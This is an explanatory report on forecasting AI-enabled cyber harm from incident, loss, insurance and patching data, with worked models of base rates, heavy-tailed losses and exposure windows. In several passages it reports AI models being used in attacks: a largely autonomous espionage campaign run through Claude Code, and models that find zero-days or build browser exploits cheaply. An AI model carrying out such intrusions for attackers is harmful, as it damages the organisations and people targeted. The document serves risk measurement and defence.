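# Forecasting AI-enabled cyber harm from incident data, defender capacity and measured AI capability

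## What is being forecast and the terms it needs

Forecasting AI-enabled cyber harm means estimating how much damage computer attacks will do over a future period, and how much of that damage depends on attackers having AI. Forecasters work from four kinds of data: records of past incidents and losses, measurements of how quickly and well organisations protect themselves, tests of what AI systems can break into, and reports of what attackers do with those systems. The tests attract the most attention because AI developers run them before releasing a model and publish the scores.

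A capability score does not measure harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a model's capabilities as sources of risk and treats capability scores as inputs to a risk calculation rather than its result. It distinguishes a hazard (the source of the risk) from a harm (the bad outcome that happens). Risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity. An AI model that can break into every test system is a hazard, but the harm it causes depends on who gets hold of it, whom they attack, what defences they meet and what they manage to take.

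### The vocabulary of an attack

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets an outsider do something its owner never intended, such as reading private files or running commands. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the flaw. A patch is the developers' fix, and it protects only the people who install it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the developers do not yet know about, so they have no patch when attackers first use it.

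A test from October 2026 shows the gap between ability and harm. It appears in *Open-weight models*, a running collection of findings from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The AI model GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The victim would have to click once. The measurement is precise and worrying, but nobody can estimate the number of victims from it without also knowing how many criminals would pay the $1,000, how many people they could lure into clicking before the update arrived, and how much a hijacked browser earns.

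Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. Many ransomware groups also copy the files first and threaten to publish them. They add pressure by naming victims on public websites called leak sites, and the leak-site count is the number of victims named there.

MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour, divides an intrusion into fourteen "tactics", of which getting in is only one. Attackers study the target, prepare their tools, get in, run code, set up a way back in, gain an administrator's powers and hide from the defenders. They also steal passwords, map the network, move from machine to machine, control those machines remotely, gather data and send it out. The last tactic, "impact", is the damage, such as encrypting files. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and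 colleagues, 2025) bases its estimates on this catalogue, but cautions that real attackers skip tactics, repeat them and use them out of order.

Failure at any necessary stage can end an attack, which is one reason laboratory results are a poor guide to real attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that these networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. A model that completes every stage there may still fail at a company whose staff monitor the network.

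### From the first AI-run campaign to open-weight models

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, noticed attackers using its programming tool Claude Code to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The company believes this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack in which humans did little of the work. The attackers tried roughly thirty targets and got into a few.

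On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to release it generally. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that one flaw in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, was 27 years old. Anthropic gave access to selected companies and to organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. According to AISI, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April, represent some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since it began testing in 2023.

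Both of those models are closed, meaning that users reach them only through the developer, who can monitor use, refuse requests and ban accounts. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's safeguards. On 16 June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.2. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged its cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. Z.ai announced the successor, GLM-5.3, on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company held back the weights for two weeks of safety work because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting flaws. The weights have been available for download since 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), less than five months after the Mythos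 Preview announcement.

How close GLM-5.3 comes to Mythos Preview is less clear than those dates suggest. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who write for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, liken the two models in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* because both can build complete exploits on their own. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses an index of cyber test results to place GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August gives January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Both can be right if GLM-5.3 builds complete exploits less reliably than Mythos Preview. Not every strong open-weight model has this skill. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites a joint US and British test in July in which Kimi K3, another Chinese model, failed to run code of its choosing on any of 41 exploit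 tasks, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, succeeded on an average of 20.

For a forecaster, the change in access matters as much as the change in skill. Until late August, a company decided which customers could use a model this strong. Since then, anyone with enough computing hardware has been able to run GLM-5.3, and Z.ai cannot withdraw it.

### Four factors

The usual bridge from ability to harm is a multiplication. Murray and colleagues estimate, for one type of attack at a time,

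$$\text{expected annual harm} = N \times a \times p \times L$$

where $N$ is the number of actors (people or groups who mount this type of attack), $a$ the number of attempts each makes per year, $p$ the probability that an attempt succeeds, and $L$ the loss per success. Expected annual harm is the average yearly loss over all outcomes, each weighted by its probability. It need not resemble any actual year. A 1% chance of a $10 billion disaster contributes $100 million to it, though in 99 years out of 100 that disaster costs nothing.

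Take some illustrative figures. Fifty ransomware groups make 200 attempts each per year, 2% of attempts succeed, and a success costs the victim $500,000:

$$50 \times 200 \times 0.02 \times \$500{,}000 = \$100 \text{ million}$$

Suppose 50 groups make 200 attempts each, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success causes a loss of $500,000. That is 10,000 attempts, 200 victims and $100 million in harm. If AI raises each of these four factors by 30%, 65 groups make 260 attempts each, 2.6% of attempts succeed, and each success causes a loss of $650,000. The total harm rises to about $286 million, which is $1.3^4$, or about 2.9, times the original.

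AI uplift is the change AI makes to an attacker's success, speed, number of attacks or damage, compared with the same attacker without AI. Each kind of uplift can be represented in the four factors. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), starts from the three terms common in safety engineering (frequency, probability and harm) and splits frequency into actors and attempts, because AI could draw in new attackers and, separately, make existing ones faster. Writing total harm as the product of the four factors also shows where people disagree. Someone who expects harm to track AI capability will assume that all four factors rise together, while someone who thinks attackers don't have enough ways to turn access into money, or enough people to run an intrusion, will hold one factor constant or assume that it falls as another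 rises.

For past data, the identity is true by definition. If $a$ is total attempts divided by actors, $p$ is successes divided by attempts and $L$ is total loss divided by successes, the intermediate terms cancel to leave total loss. The result can be wrong when the factors come from sources that count differently. For example, one source might count an attempt as a sustained effort against one company, while another counts every malicious email. The fifty groups might make 10,000 attempts in the first sense and a million in the second. A success rate of 2% per company and 0.02% per email both give 200 victims. Multiplying the million emails by the 2% rate gives 20,000 victims, which is a hundred times too many, and the mistake can't be detected from the arithmetic alone.

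The future values are also uncertain and may move together. If whatever makes attacks more frequent also makes them more successful, multiplying best guesses will usually understate harm. Suppose there are still fifty groups and a $500,000 loss per successful attack, but two kinds of year are equally likely. In a quiet year, each group makes 100 attempts and 1% succeed. In a busy year, perhaps after a good new exploit has spread, each makes 300 attempts and 3% succeed. The averages are still 200 attempts and a 2% success rate, which multiply to four successes per group. But each group has one success in the quiet year and nine in the busy one, an average of five, so expected harm is $125 million instead of $100 million.

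### Three things "AI-enabled harm" can mean

Before estimating any of the factors, a forecaster must decide which harm the total covers. People use "AI-enabled cyber harm" for at least three quantities. Total cyber harm is all damage from cyberattacks, regardless of who carried them out or how. Harm in which AI was used is the damage from incidents in which attackers used AI at some point. Counterfactual harm is the harm that would not have happened if attackers had lacked AI.

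In an invented incident, a ransomware group breaks into a freight company and causes $2 million in losses. Investigators find that the group used a language model to write the email that got it in and to pick out the most damaging files to threaten the company with. They judge that without AI the group would still have had a 70% chance of getting in, and that a successful break-in would have caused $1.5 million in losses because the threat would have been weaker. The expected loss without AI is 70% of $1.5 million, or $1.05 million, so the counterfactual part of the loss is $950,000.

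| What the forecaster counts | Loss | Victims |
|---|---|---|
| Total cyber harm | $2,000,000 | 1 |
| Harm in which AI was used | $2,000,000 | 1 |
| Counterfactual harm | $950,000 | 0.3 |

If the group had used AI only to translate its ransom note, the counterfactual loss might have been close to zero, while the other two entries would have stayed at $2 million. "Harm in which AI was used" is therefore a poor measure to forecast over several years. Once most attackers use AI for something, this measure approaches total harm whether or not AI makes any difference. It also depends on what investigators can see, and an attacker who runs an open-weight model on private hardware leaves no record with any AI company.

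Governments and AI developers usually want to know the counterfactual harm, since it bears on whether to restrict a model, but nobody can observe it. It can include attacks in which nobody found AI. A group that automates half its work may use the time it saves to attack another company entirely by hand, and that attack would not have happened without AI. Adding up incidents one at a time can also overstate the harm. If the group can negotiate with only twenty victims a year, then without AI it might have spent those weeks on some other freight company, and the yearly total would have changed much less than the table implies.

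Murray and colleagues approach the counterfactual by estimating a baseline, in which attackers have no AI or none that helps, and then the same scenario with AI. They call the difference "marginal risk". Their definition has every attacker in the scenario making full use of AI, and they assume complete access to the model's dangerous abilities. This is a reasonable way to estimate what a model could do in the wrong hands, but as a forecast for a particular year it will be too high if half the attackers have not changed how they work. The baseline also becomes harder to estimate with time. They drew most of its statistics from roughly the two or three years before their 2025 report, when few attackers used AI. A forecaster working in late 2026 has to update those figures for changes in software, defences and the criminal market while still assuming that attackers have no AI, which is no longer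 the case anywhere.

Counterfactual harm is the actual harm minus the harm that would have occurred if attackers had no AI but defenders still had theirs. It can be large even in a year when total harm falls, if defenders used AI to repair flaws faster than attackers used it to find them.

In practice, forecasters can estimate counterfactual harm by forecasting total harm twice, once with the expected AI uplift and once without it, and taking the difference. Only the forecast with uplift can be checked against data, so a forecaster who gets the total right may still have the AI share badly wrong.

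### Victims, dollars or hours

A forecast of harm also needs a unit, because the choice of unit can change the conclusion. In the earlier illustration, fifty ransomware groups had 200 victims and caused $100 million in losses, an average of $500,000 per successful attack. If AI brought in fifty more groups that targeted small firms, the number of victims could double to 400 while the average loss fell to $250,000. Total losses would still be $100 million. An analyst counting victims would report that AI had doubled ransomware harm, while an analyst adding up losses would report no effect.

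Murray and colleagues use US dollars throughout for simplicity, though they note that attacks can also cause psychological, reputational and physical harm, and even loss of life. Dollars allow comparison across types of attack and fit the factor $L$ directly, but the total depends on which losses are counted. A ransom is a loss to the victim but income to the criminal, lost sales may go to a competitor, and an estimate that includes reputational damage can be many times larger than one that covers only repairs. Anthropic puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at around $500 billion a year but says it is hard to estimate. The near-tripling in the earlier example adds $186 million, less than 0.04% of that total, which would be too small to distinguish from error in the estimate.

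Victims can be counted more easily and sooner than financial losses can be added up, but a count gives a dental practice the same weight as a national airline. Hours of lost service measure disruption that neither money nor victim counts capture. An attack that closes a hospital's emergency department for five days may cost far less than a retailer would lose over the same period, but patients go 120 hours without their nearest emergency care. For hospitals, water and electricity, the better measure is probably hours multiplied by the number of people affected. None of these units measures espionage well. The 2025 campaign against about thirty targets caused no reported loss of service, and the value of what the attackers copied depends on what a foreign government does with it.

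A forecaster can use more than one unit, and probably should for ransomware. But the forecaster has to choose one unit for each forecast before the results come in, or there will always be some unit by which the forecast was correct.

### A question that events can settle

Two people could argue over the answer to "Will AI significantly increase ransomware attacks?" for years after the fact. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues say that words like "significantly" make a prediction hard to falsify, and they prefer claims of the form "an X% probability of more than $Y in annual damages". A prediction that damages will rise tenfold is easier to falsify, because everyone will notice if they don't.

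A usable question names a population, a period, a threshold and a data source. The vague question above lacks all of these, and it also leaves open whether "increase" refers to attempts, victims or money. Here is a better version:

> On 31 January 2028, will the public tracker ransomware.live list more than 5,000 US-based organisations that ransomware groups first named on a leak site in 2027?

The threshold is illustrative. A forecaster would set it near the middle of the range of plausible outcomes, since we learn little from a question that is 99% certain to resolve one way, or would ask the same question at several thresholds. The January date allows time for trackers to add late entries and correct old ones. The words "first named" prevent a victim from being counted twice when a second group posts the same stolen files. The terms should also name a replacement source in case the tracker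 shuts down. The leak-site count is still an incomplete record of ransomware, but these terms let two people who disagree about AI agree on whose forecast of the count was right.

A forecast can be settled if it gives the probability that actual damage, as reported by a named source, will exceed a stated figure. The methodology paper offers another model sentence, in which a given benchmark score would justify 90% confidence that *expected* annual damage will exceed $1 billion. No event can settle that claim, because a year with $300 million in damage is compatible with an expectation above $1 billion if most of the expectation comes from rare disasters.

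The rewritten ransomware question no longer mentions AI. It covers total harm from one type of attack, and the count could pass 5,000 because of a war, a police operation that splits one large group into six small ones, or a single flaw in popular software. One way to bring AI back in is to ask the question twice, once on the condition that an open-weight model reaches a stated score on a named cyber test by 30 June 2027, and once on the condition that none does. The gap between the two probabilities shows how closely the forecaster ties ransomware to AI capability. However, only one of the conditions will come true, so only one of the two forecasts can be scored. The gap also reflects whatever else would differ in a world with the stronger model, including how defenders would use it.

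## Estimating base rates from incident and loss data

A base rate is how often an event happened in a defined group and period, before any adjustment for AI. To estimate one, a forecaster chooses the group, finds its size, sets the period, corrects for unreported events and works out how fast the rate was already changing. Each step is harder than it sounds, mostly because every source of cyber incident data records only a selected subset of incidents.

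### The group, the denominator and the period

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and Home Office survey a representative sample of businesses every year. In DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), 43% of businesses reported a breach or attack in the previous twelve months. 19% were victims of a cyber crime, 3% were victims of a cyber crime other than phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money), and 1% were hit by ransomware. Any of these figures could be used as "the rate at which British businesses get attacked", but the highest is 43 times the lowest. Cyber crime affected 17% of the smallest businesses and 48% of large ones, so a forecaster who applies the national 19% to large companies starts with an error bigger than most plausible effects of AI.

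The denominator of a base rate, the number of firms at risk, causes more trouble than the count of incidents. The *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), from the research firm Cyentia Institute, uses a commercial dataset of more than 150,000 incidents that left some public trace, such as a breach notice, a company filing or a lawsuit. It estimates that a typical firm's chance of at least one incident in the next year rose from 2.5% in 2008 to 9.3% in 2024. It also counts about 12,000 incidents a year. Even if each one hit a different firm, 12,000 is 9.3% of only about 129,000 firms, while DSIT's figures imply that the UK alone has about 1.4 million businesses. So the 9.3% probably describes the sort of firm that turns up in public records, and it can't describe businesses in general. Applying it to all British businesses would predict about 130,000 incidents a year in the UK alone, eleven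 times Cyentia's annual count for its whole dataset.

The period used to estimate a base rate has to be long enough to contain a decent number of events and recent enough to resemble the future, and for rare events these aims conflict. Suppose 2,000 businesses answer a survey and 1% report ransomware. That is 20 firms, and in a typical year chance would move the count by about $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$ in either direction. In the latest edition of DSIT's Cyber Security Breaches Survey, the ransomware figure fell from 3% to 1%, but both percentages are rounded, so the ratio between the unrounded figures could be anything from less than 2 to 7. The Office for Statistics Regulation, in its *Compliance review of statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* (2026), recommended that DSIT state its margins of error more plainly.

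Data for the most recent months are also the least complete. Cyentia's data showed a sharp drop in incidents in the last quarter of 2024. When its researchers checked that quarter against Feedly, a service that tracks attacks as they come to light, they found more than 3,500 incidents and no drop. A forecaster who fitted a trend through that quarter would have predicted a decline that didn't happen.

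### What each source leaves out

Americans report cybercrime to the FBI through its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in losses, about 85% of it from fraud. Ransomware accounts for only 3,611 complaints and $32.3 million, or roughly $9,000 per complaint. The FBI calls this ransomware loss rate "artificially low" because it normally excludes lost business, wages, equipment and outside repair work, some victims report no loss amount, and reports made directly to FBI field offices aren't counted. The published crime types also add up to only about 768,000 complaints, so nearly a quarter of complaints have no type in the table, and some of those may be ransomware.

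The British survey shows how much the complaint count may miss. One percent of 1.4 million businesses is about 14,000, in an economy much smaller than America's. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because DSIT counts attacks as well as breaches and so presumably includes some failed ransomware attacks.

Breach notification data depends on what the law requires companies to disclose. US states require companies to report certain incidents, and listed companies also disclose some in filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Discerning Cyber Risk* (2026) combines both sources to study large listed companies. It argues that a large firm operates in so many states that at least one will require a report. That argument is much weaker for a small firm in one state. State laws also mostly concern personal data, so an attack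 that stops a factory without exposing personal records may not produce a notice.

Insurers, unlike the police, have a list of everyone who could have made a claim. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) gives yearly claims per 100 US policies. From 2020 to 2025 the rate ranged from about 1 to 2.6 for clients with less than $100 million in revenue, and from about 9 to 26 for those with at least $1 billion. These are among the best data available on frequency, but they cover only policyholders. Only 47% of British businesses have any cyber cover, and insurers often require certain defences before they sell it. Claims data also omit losses that do not exceed the deductible or that the policy excludes.

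Total cyber insurance claims depend on the number of policies as well as the risk to each firm. Security Magazine cites figures from the ratings agency AM Best in which US cyber premiums fell to $9.14 billion while claims rose 40%. If prices fell and more firms bought cover, claims could rise that much with no increase in the risk to any one firm.

Incident-response firms, which companies hire to investigate break-ins, see more technical detail than anyone else. Verizon pools case data from many contributors for its yearly breach report, but Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026), by the same team, calls those data "a sample of convenience". Such a sample can help estimate what share of investigated breaches began with a stolen password, but not the chance that a firm suffers a breach. The caseload can also grow simply because another contributor joins. The widely quoted yearly study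 by IBM and the Ponemon Institute has the same limit, because all 602 organisations in the latest edition had suffered a breach, according to IBM's *AI-powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026).

Victim surveys avoid most of these filters because researchers choose whom to ask. They still miss break-ins the victim never noticed, and they seldom include enough very large losses. DSIT says that rare, expensive incidents are "persistently difficult to measure robustly within a survey of this size".

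Loss datasets such as the one Cyentia uses have the opposite weakness, because they record large incidents and miss most small ones. Which incidents they record also depends on what the law requires firms to report. Cyentia found a growing cluster of small losses in its data, mostly from accidental disclosures, and suspects that new rules forced firms to publish incidents they would once have kept quiet. Such a rule raises the number of recorded incidents and lowers the average recorded loss, even if attackers do nothing differently.

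### Correcting for crimes nobody reported

The simplest correction for underreporting is to divide the reported count by the share of victims who report, so if 10% report, the true count is ten times the reported one. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) collects the available estimates of that share. A former head of IC3 put it at 10% to 12% of American victims in 2016, the UK's National Crime Agency puts it at around 14% for fraud, and for businesses it appears to be between 10% and 18%. In DSIT's latest survey, 40% of businesses reported their most disruptive breach to someone outside the organisation, though not necessarily to the police.

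Lukosiute and colleagues show what the correction does to the FBI's 2024 total of $16.6 billion. They multiply by 10 for under-reporting and by 3.8 to scale from the American economy to the world's:

$$\$16.6 \text{ billion} \times 10 \times 3.8 = \$630.8 \text{ billion}$$

With a reporting rate of 90%, which they regard as extreme, the estimate would be about $70 billion. Nearly all of the spread comes from the reporting rate, which nobody has measured well.

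This correction is also more accurate for the number of victims than for the amount they lost. Suppose there are 1,000 crimes. In 900 of them, the victim loses $1,000 and 5% of victims report it. In the other 100, the victim loses $50,000 and 55% report it. Victims file 45 small reports and 55 large ones, so the overall reporting rate is 10%, and multiplying the 100 reports by ten gives the correct number of crimes. But the reported losses total about $2.8 million, and multiplying them by ten gives about $28 million, when the true total is $5.9 million. Lukosiute and colleagues acknowledge that people with larger losses may be more likely to report them. If so, the $630.8 billion estimate is too high for this reason alone.

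Reporting rates also change. If a publicity campaign raised the share of crimes reported from 10% to 12%, complaints would rise by a fifth even if crime stayed the same. A forecaster who applied the old multiplier would wrongly infer that crime had risen by a fifth.

### What cybercrime costs the world

Researchers have long distrusted global totals for cybercrime losses. In *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft pointed out that a few answers can easily dominate a survey of losses. If one person in a sample of 1,000 claims to have lost $50,000, scaling the survey to 200 million adults turns that answer into $10 billion of the national total. The person may have misremembered, misunderstood the question or invented the loss. Such errors don't cancel out, because respondents can't report negative losses.

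A year later, Ross Anderson of Cambridge University and colleagues took a different approach in *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012). They separated what criminals earn, what victims lose, the indirect costs to society and the cost of defence. They declined to add these into one total because people would quote it without its caveats. Defence can cost far more than criminals earn. The owners of a network of hijacked computers that sent about a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned around $2.7 million from it, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on blocking spam. In a 2019 update, they concluded that about half of all property crime, by number and by value, had moved online.

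Lukosiute and colleagues do give a total, because AI developers and governments need a baseline for measuring AI's effect. In a report for GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, they reviewed 27 estimates and then built their own from three parts. They scaled an American academic survey of individuals up to the whole world, which gave about $200 billion a year in direct losses. Scaling up DSIT's survey of British businesses gave about another $200 billion, which covers direct losses and the cost of responding to incidents. Spending on security products and services added about $100 billion. The total is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, although the report's outline gives a narrower range of $200 billion to $550 billion.

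This is probably the best available figure for the order of magnitude. Its business half relies on a UK survey that captures expensive incidents poorly. Florêncio and Herley's warning applies fairly strongly here, because the UK produces only about 3% of the world's output and each response therefore represents many firms elsewhere. The estimate also excludes business interruption, stolen intellectual property and reputational damage. A forecast of harm from attacks should exclude the $100 billion of defence spending, because otherwise a year in which companies spent more on security and suffered fewer break-ins could count as a worse year.

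Widely quoted figures in the trillions include more than direct losses from cyberattacks. The Journal of Cyber Policy's *Cybercrime To Cost The World $12.2 Trillion Annually By 2031* relays a forecast from the publisher Cybersecurity Ventures, whose definition includes lost productivity, intellectual property and reputational harm. That sum is around a tenth of the world economy's current annual output. Lukosiute and colleagues list an earlier figure of this type among the estimates with no published method. A 2018 study by Michael McGuire estimated $1.5 trillion, which an online discussion titled *Is cybercrime really costing trillions per year* breaks down into $800 billion from illegal online markets, $500 billion from corporate espionage and smaller items. Sales in illegal markets are income for the sellers, and most of the buyers would not consider themselves victims of a cyberattack.

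If the $500 billion estimate is right, AI would need to raise cybercrime by 20% to add $100 billion in damage, a level at which some AI developers say they would take extra precautions. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that nobody could observe such a rise directly in the cost data. This is clearly right for the global total, because its uncertainty is several times larger than the effect. A single source can measure change more accurately than it measures the level. If a survey misses two thirds of losses every year, its total is far too low but its growth rate is correct, as long as the questions, the sample and people's willingness to answer all stay the same.

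### Why average losses mislead

The typical cost of an incident depends enormously on whom one asks.

| Whose losses | Measure | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| British businesses with a breach or attack (DSIT) | Median cost of the worst one in a year | £0 |
| The same businesses (DSIT) | 95th percentile | £4,000 |
| US ransomware complaints (FBI) | Mean | About $9,000 |
| Publicly recorded incidents, 2015–2024 (Cyentia Institute) | Median | $603,000 |
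| 602 breached organisations (IBM) | Mean | $4.99 million |
| Publicly recorded incidents, 2015–2024 (Cyentia Institute) | Mean | $14 million |

Part of this range comes from the filters, but the choice between mean and median matters even within one dataset. Cyentia's mean is 23 times its median. In the previous British edition, *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025), the mean cost of a business's worst breach was £3,550 among businesses that gave a cost above zero.

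Means and medians diverge like this when a distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that very large values are rare but not rare enough to ignore. The Pareto distribution is the standard example. With an exponent of 1 and a minimum loss $m$, the probability that a loss exceeds $x$ is

$$P(X > x) = \frac{m}{x}$$

for any $x$ above $m$. Take a minimum of $100,000. Half of losses exceed $200,000, one in a hundred exceeds $10 million, and one in 100,000 exceeds $10 billion. Without an upper limit the mean is infinite. Real losses do have a limit, so suppose that no loss can exceed a cap $C$ and that any larger loss counts as exactly $C$. Adding up the probabilities $P(X > x)$ from zero to the cap gives the mean:

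$$m + \int_m^C \frac{m}{x}\,dx = m\left(1 + \ln\frac{C}{m}\right)$$

The mean loss is about $560,000 with a cap of $10 million and about $1.25 million with a cap of $10 billion. The median is $200,000 in both cases. Each tenfold increase in the cap adds about $230,000 to the mean, because losses ten times as large are a tenth as likely.

So an assumption about the worst 1% of incidents more than doubles the average loss, and a forecaster with records of 100 incidents has very little evidence about those. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 exceeds $10 million, and in that case an analyst might reasonably but wrongly conclude that such losses don't happen. The average in such data also tends to rise as the dataset grows, since a larger sample is more likely to contain a disaster. A database that doubles its coverage can therefore show a higher average loss even if incidents haven't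 become more severe.

Suppose AI made every loss 30% larger. In a sample of 400 incidents from this distribution, the median has a random error of about $10,000, so a rise from $200,000 to $260,000 would be easy to detect. With a cap of $10 billion, the random error in the mean is about $2.2 million, which is larger than the mean itself, so the same sample would provide almost no evidence of a 30% rise in the mean.

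Ransomware complaints to the FBI from people aged 60 and over rose from 175 in 2023 to 208 in 2024 and 358 in 2025. Reported losses fell 93%, from $635,548 to $43,199, and then rose 130-fold to $5.6 million. Someone with only the dollar figures would miss the fairly steady rise in complaints, which was faster in the second year.

Large companies' losses follow a distribution of the same shape, on a larger scale. An earlier edition of the Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2020) covered the biggest cyber losses of 2015 to 2019. Its 103 events cost $18 billion in total, with a median of $47 million. Five cost more than $1 billion each, and NotPetya, destructive malware that spread around the world in 2017, caused nearly a fifth of the total.

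For most questions about AI, a forecaster should predict a count. The number of victims shows whether attackers are reaching more people, and the number of losses above $10 million or $100 million gives some indication of severity without being dominated by one event. The median suits questions about the typical victim, such as what a small firm should budget for, but it can miss a rise in losses at large firms. Insurance Journal's *Chubb* (2026) reports that the insurer's average claim from large US companies rose from about $2.2 million in 2024 to about $4.4 million in 2025, while claims from small firms stayed stable. Small firms hold far more policies in most insurance markets, so the median across all claims could easily have stayed about the same. Because losses are heavy-tailed, though, a handful of very expensive claims could also have doubled the average.

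Some decisions require an estimate of total losses in dollars. For example, a government can't use a median to decide whether a protective measure is worth $1 billion. For these decisions, the forecaster should give a range of probabilities for the total, state the cap, and show how the answer changes with a different cap.

### Separating a trend from an AI effect

Losses reported to the FBI rose 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022. Since then, losses have grown more slowly, by between 21% and 33% a year, including 26% in 2025. A forecaster therefore can't use the previous year's losses as the no-AI baseline and attribute any increase to AI. AI may still have had an effect, because losses might have levelled off without it.

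In Cyentia's series, the rate rose from 2.5% to 9.3% over 16 years, which is growth of nearly 9% a year. If the causes of that growth, including new disclosure laws and the spread of ransomware, kept pushing the rate up at the same pace, it would reach about 11% in 2026 even without any added effect from AI. The series was also flat for several years in the mid-2010s before growth picked up again around 2019. A reasonable projection therefore runs from no growth to well above 9% a year, and an AI effect would be visible in these data only if it pushed the rate outside that range.

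In 2025 the FBI began to label complaints as "AI related" whenever the information reported contained a reference to AI. The label covers 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, including $632 million from investment scams, but it can miss AI use or wrongly suggest it. The FBI points out that a victim who never realised a chatbot wrote the messages won't mention AI. Someone who lost money on a fake "AI trading" scheme may well mention it even if the criminals used none. For ransomware the label is nearly useless so far, with 16 complaints and no reported losses. Ransomware victims see a ransom note and locked files, and have little way of knowing how the attackers got in or what tools they used.

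A base rate from 2025 already reflects attackers' use of AI that year. Multiplying it by AI's full effect, measured against attackers with no AI, counts part of that effect twice. The multiplier for a 2027 forecast should cover only the change in AI's effect since 2025.

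## Turning patching and security data into a measure of exposure

A base rate from past incidents reflects how well organisations defended themselves at the time. If they now patch more slowly, or attackers exploit new flaws sooner, next year's rate will be higher even if the attackers are the same. To adjust for this, a forecaster needs to estimate how long systems stay open to attack and how much other defences reduce the chance of a break-in.

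### From patching speed to an exposure window

Patch latency is the time between a software company releasing a fix and a given organisation installing it. Time to exploit is the time from the fix's release to the first known attack on the flaw, and it is negative if attacks come first. The exposure window is the time during which the flaw is under attack and a given system is unpatched. If attacks begin 5 days after the release, the window is 15 days for an owner who patches on day 20 and zero for one who patches on day 3.

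Owners patch at different times, so the calculation needs a survival curve $S(t)$, the share of systems still unpatched $t$ days after the fix. If attacks begin on day $T$, the average exposure window over all systems is the area under the curve from that day on:

$$W(T) = \int_T^\infty S(t)\,dt$$

Nobody can patch before the fix exists, so $S(t) = 1$ for negative $t$. As an illustration, suppose owners patch half of the remaining systems every 30 days. Then $S(t) = 2^{-t/30}$, and

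$$W(T) = \frac{30}{\ln 2}\,2^{-T/30} \approx 43.3 \times 2^{-T/30} \quad \text{for } T \ge 0$$

For attacks that start before the fix, the average is 43.3 days plus the head start.

| Attacks begin | Mean exposure, 30-day half-life | Mean exposure, 15-day half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 63 days after the fix | 10 days | 1 day |
| 5 days after | 39 days | 17 days |
| Same day | 43 days | 22 days |
| 7 days before | 50 days | 29 days |

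Exposure nearly quadruples when attacks begin 5 days after a fix is released instead of 63. Beginning on the day of release adds only another 12%, and an attacker who needs an hour gains almost nothing over one who needs a day. By then attackers are ahead of nearly every owner, and exposure depends mostly on how fast the owners patch. Attacks that begin before the release still add one day of exposure for each day of head start.

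In the four-factor product, exposure mainly affects $p$, the chance that an attempt succeeds. If attackers break into exposed systems at a constant rate, raising mean exposure from 39 days to 50 leads to about 30% more break-ins through that flaw. According to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), 31% of breaches began with attackers exploiting a vulnerability, up from 20% a year earlier. So a 30% rise in breaches that begin this way would raise total breaches by about 9%, if other breaches stayed the same.

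### What the mean time to exploit leaves out

The best-known figures on attackers' speed come from Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins. The mean time to exploit fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant* gives 32 days for 2021–22 and five for 2023, and *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates −7 days for 2025. By 2023, when AI models were still poor at writing exploits, 58 days of the 70-day fall had already happened, so a forecaster shouldn't extend the whole trend as if AI had caused it.

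The series covers only flaws that attackers are known to have used. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that Mandiant had 138 of these for 2023, of which attackers used 97 as zero-days and 41 only after the fix. Because the mean combines the two groups, a change in the mix can move it. If attackers use zero-days an average of 30 days before the fix and other flaws an average of 40 days after it, the mean is 5 days when the groups are equal in size. If zero-days grow to 70% of the total, the mean drops to −9 days, although no attacker has become faster. Mandiant's analysts think that better detection may explain part of the growth in the zero-day share, in which case some of the fall in the mean reflects that better detection.

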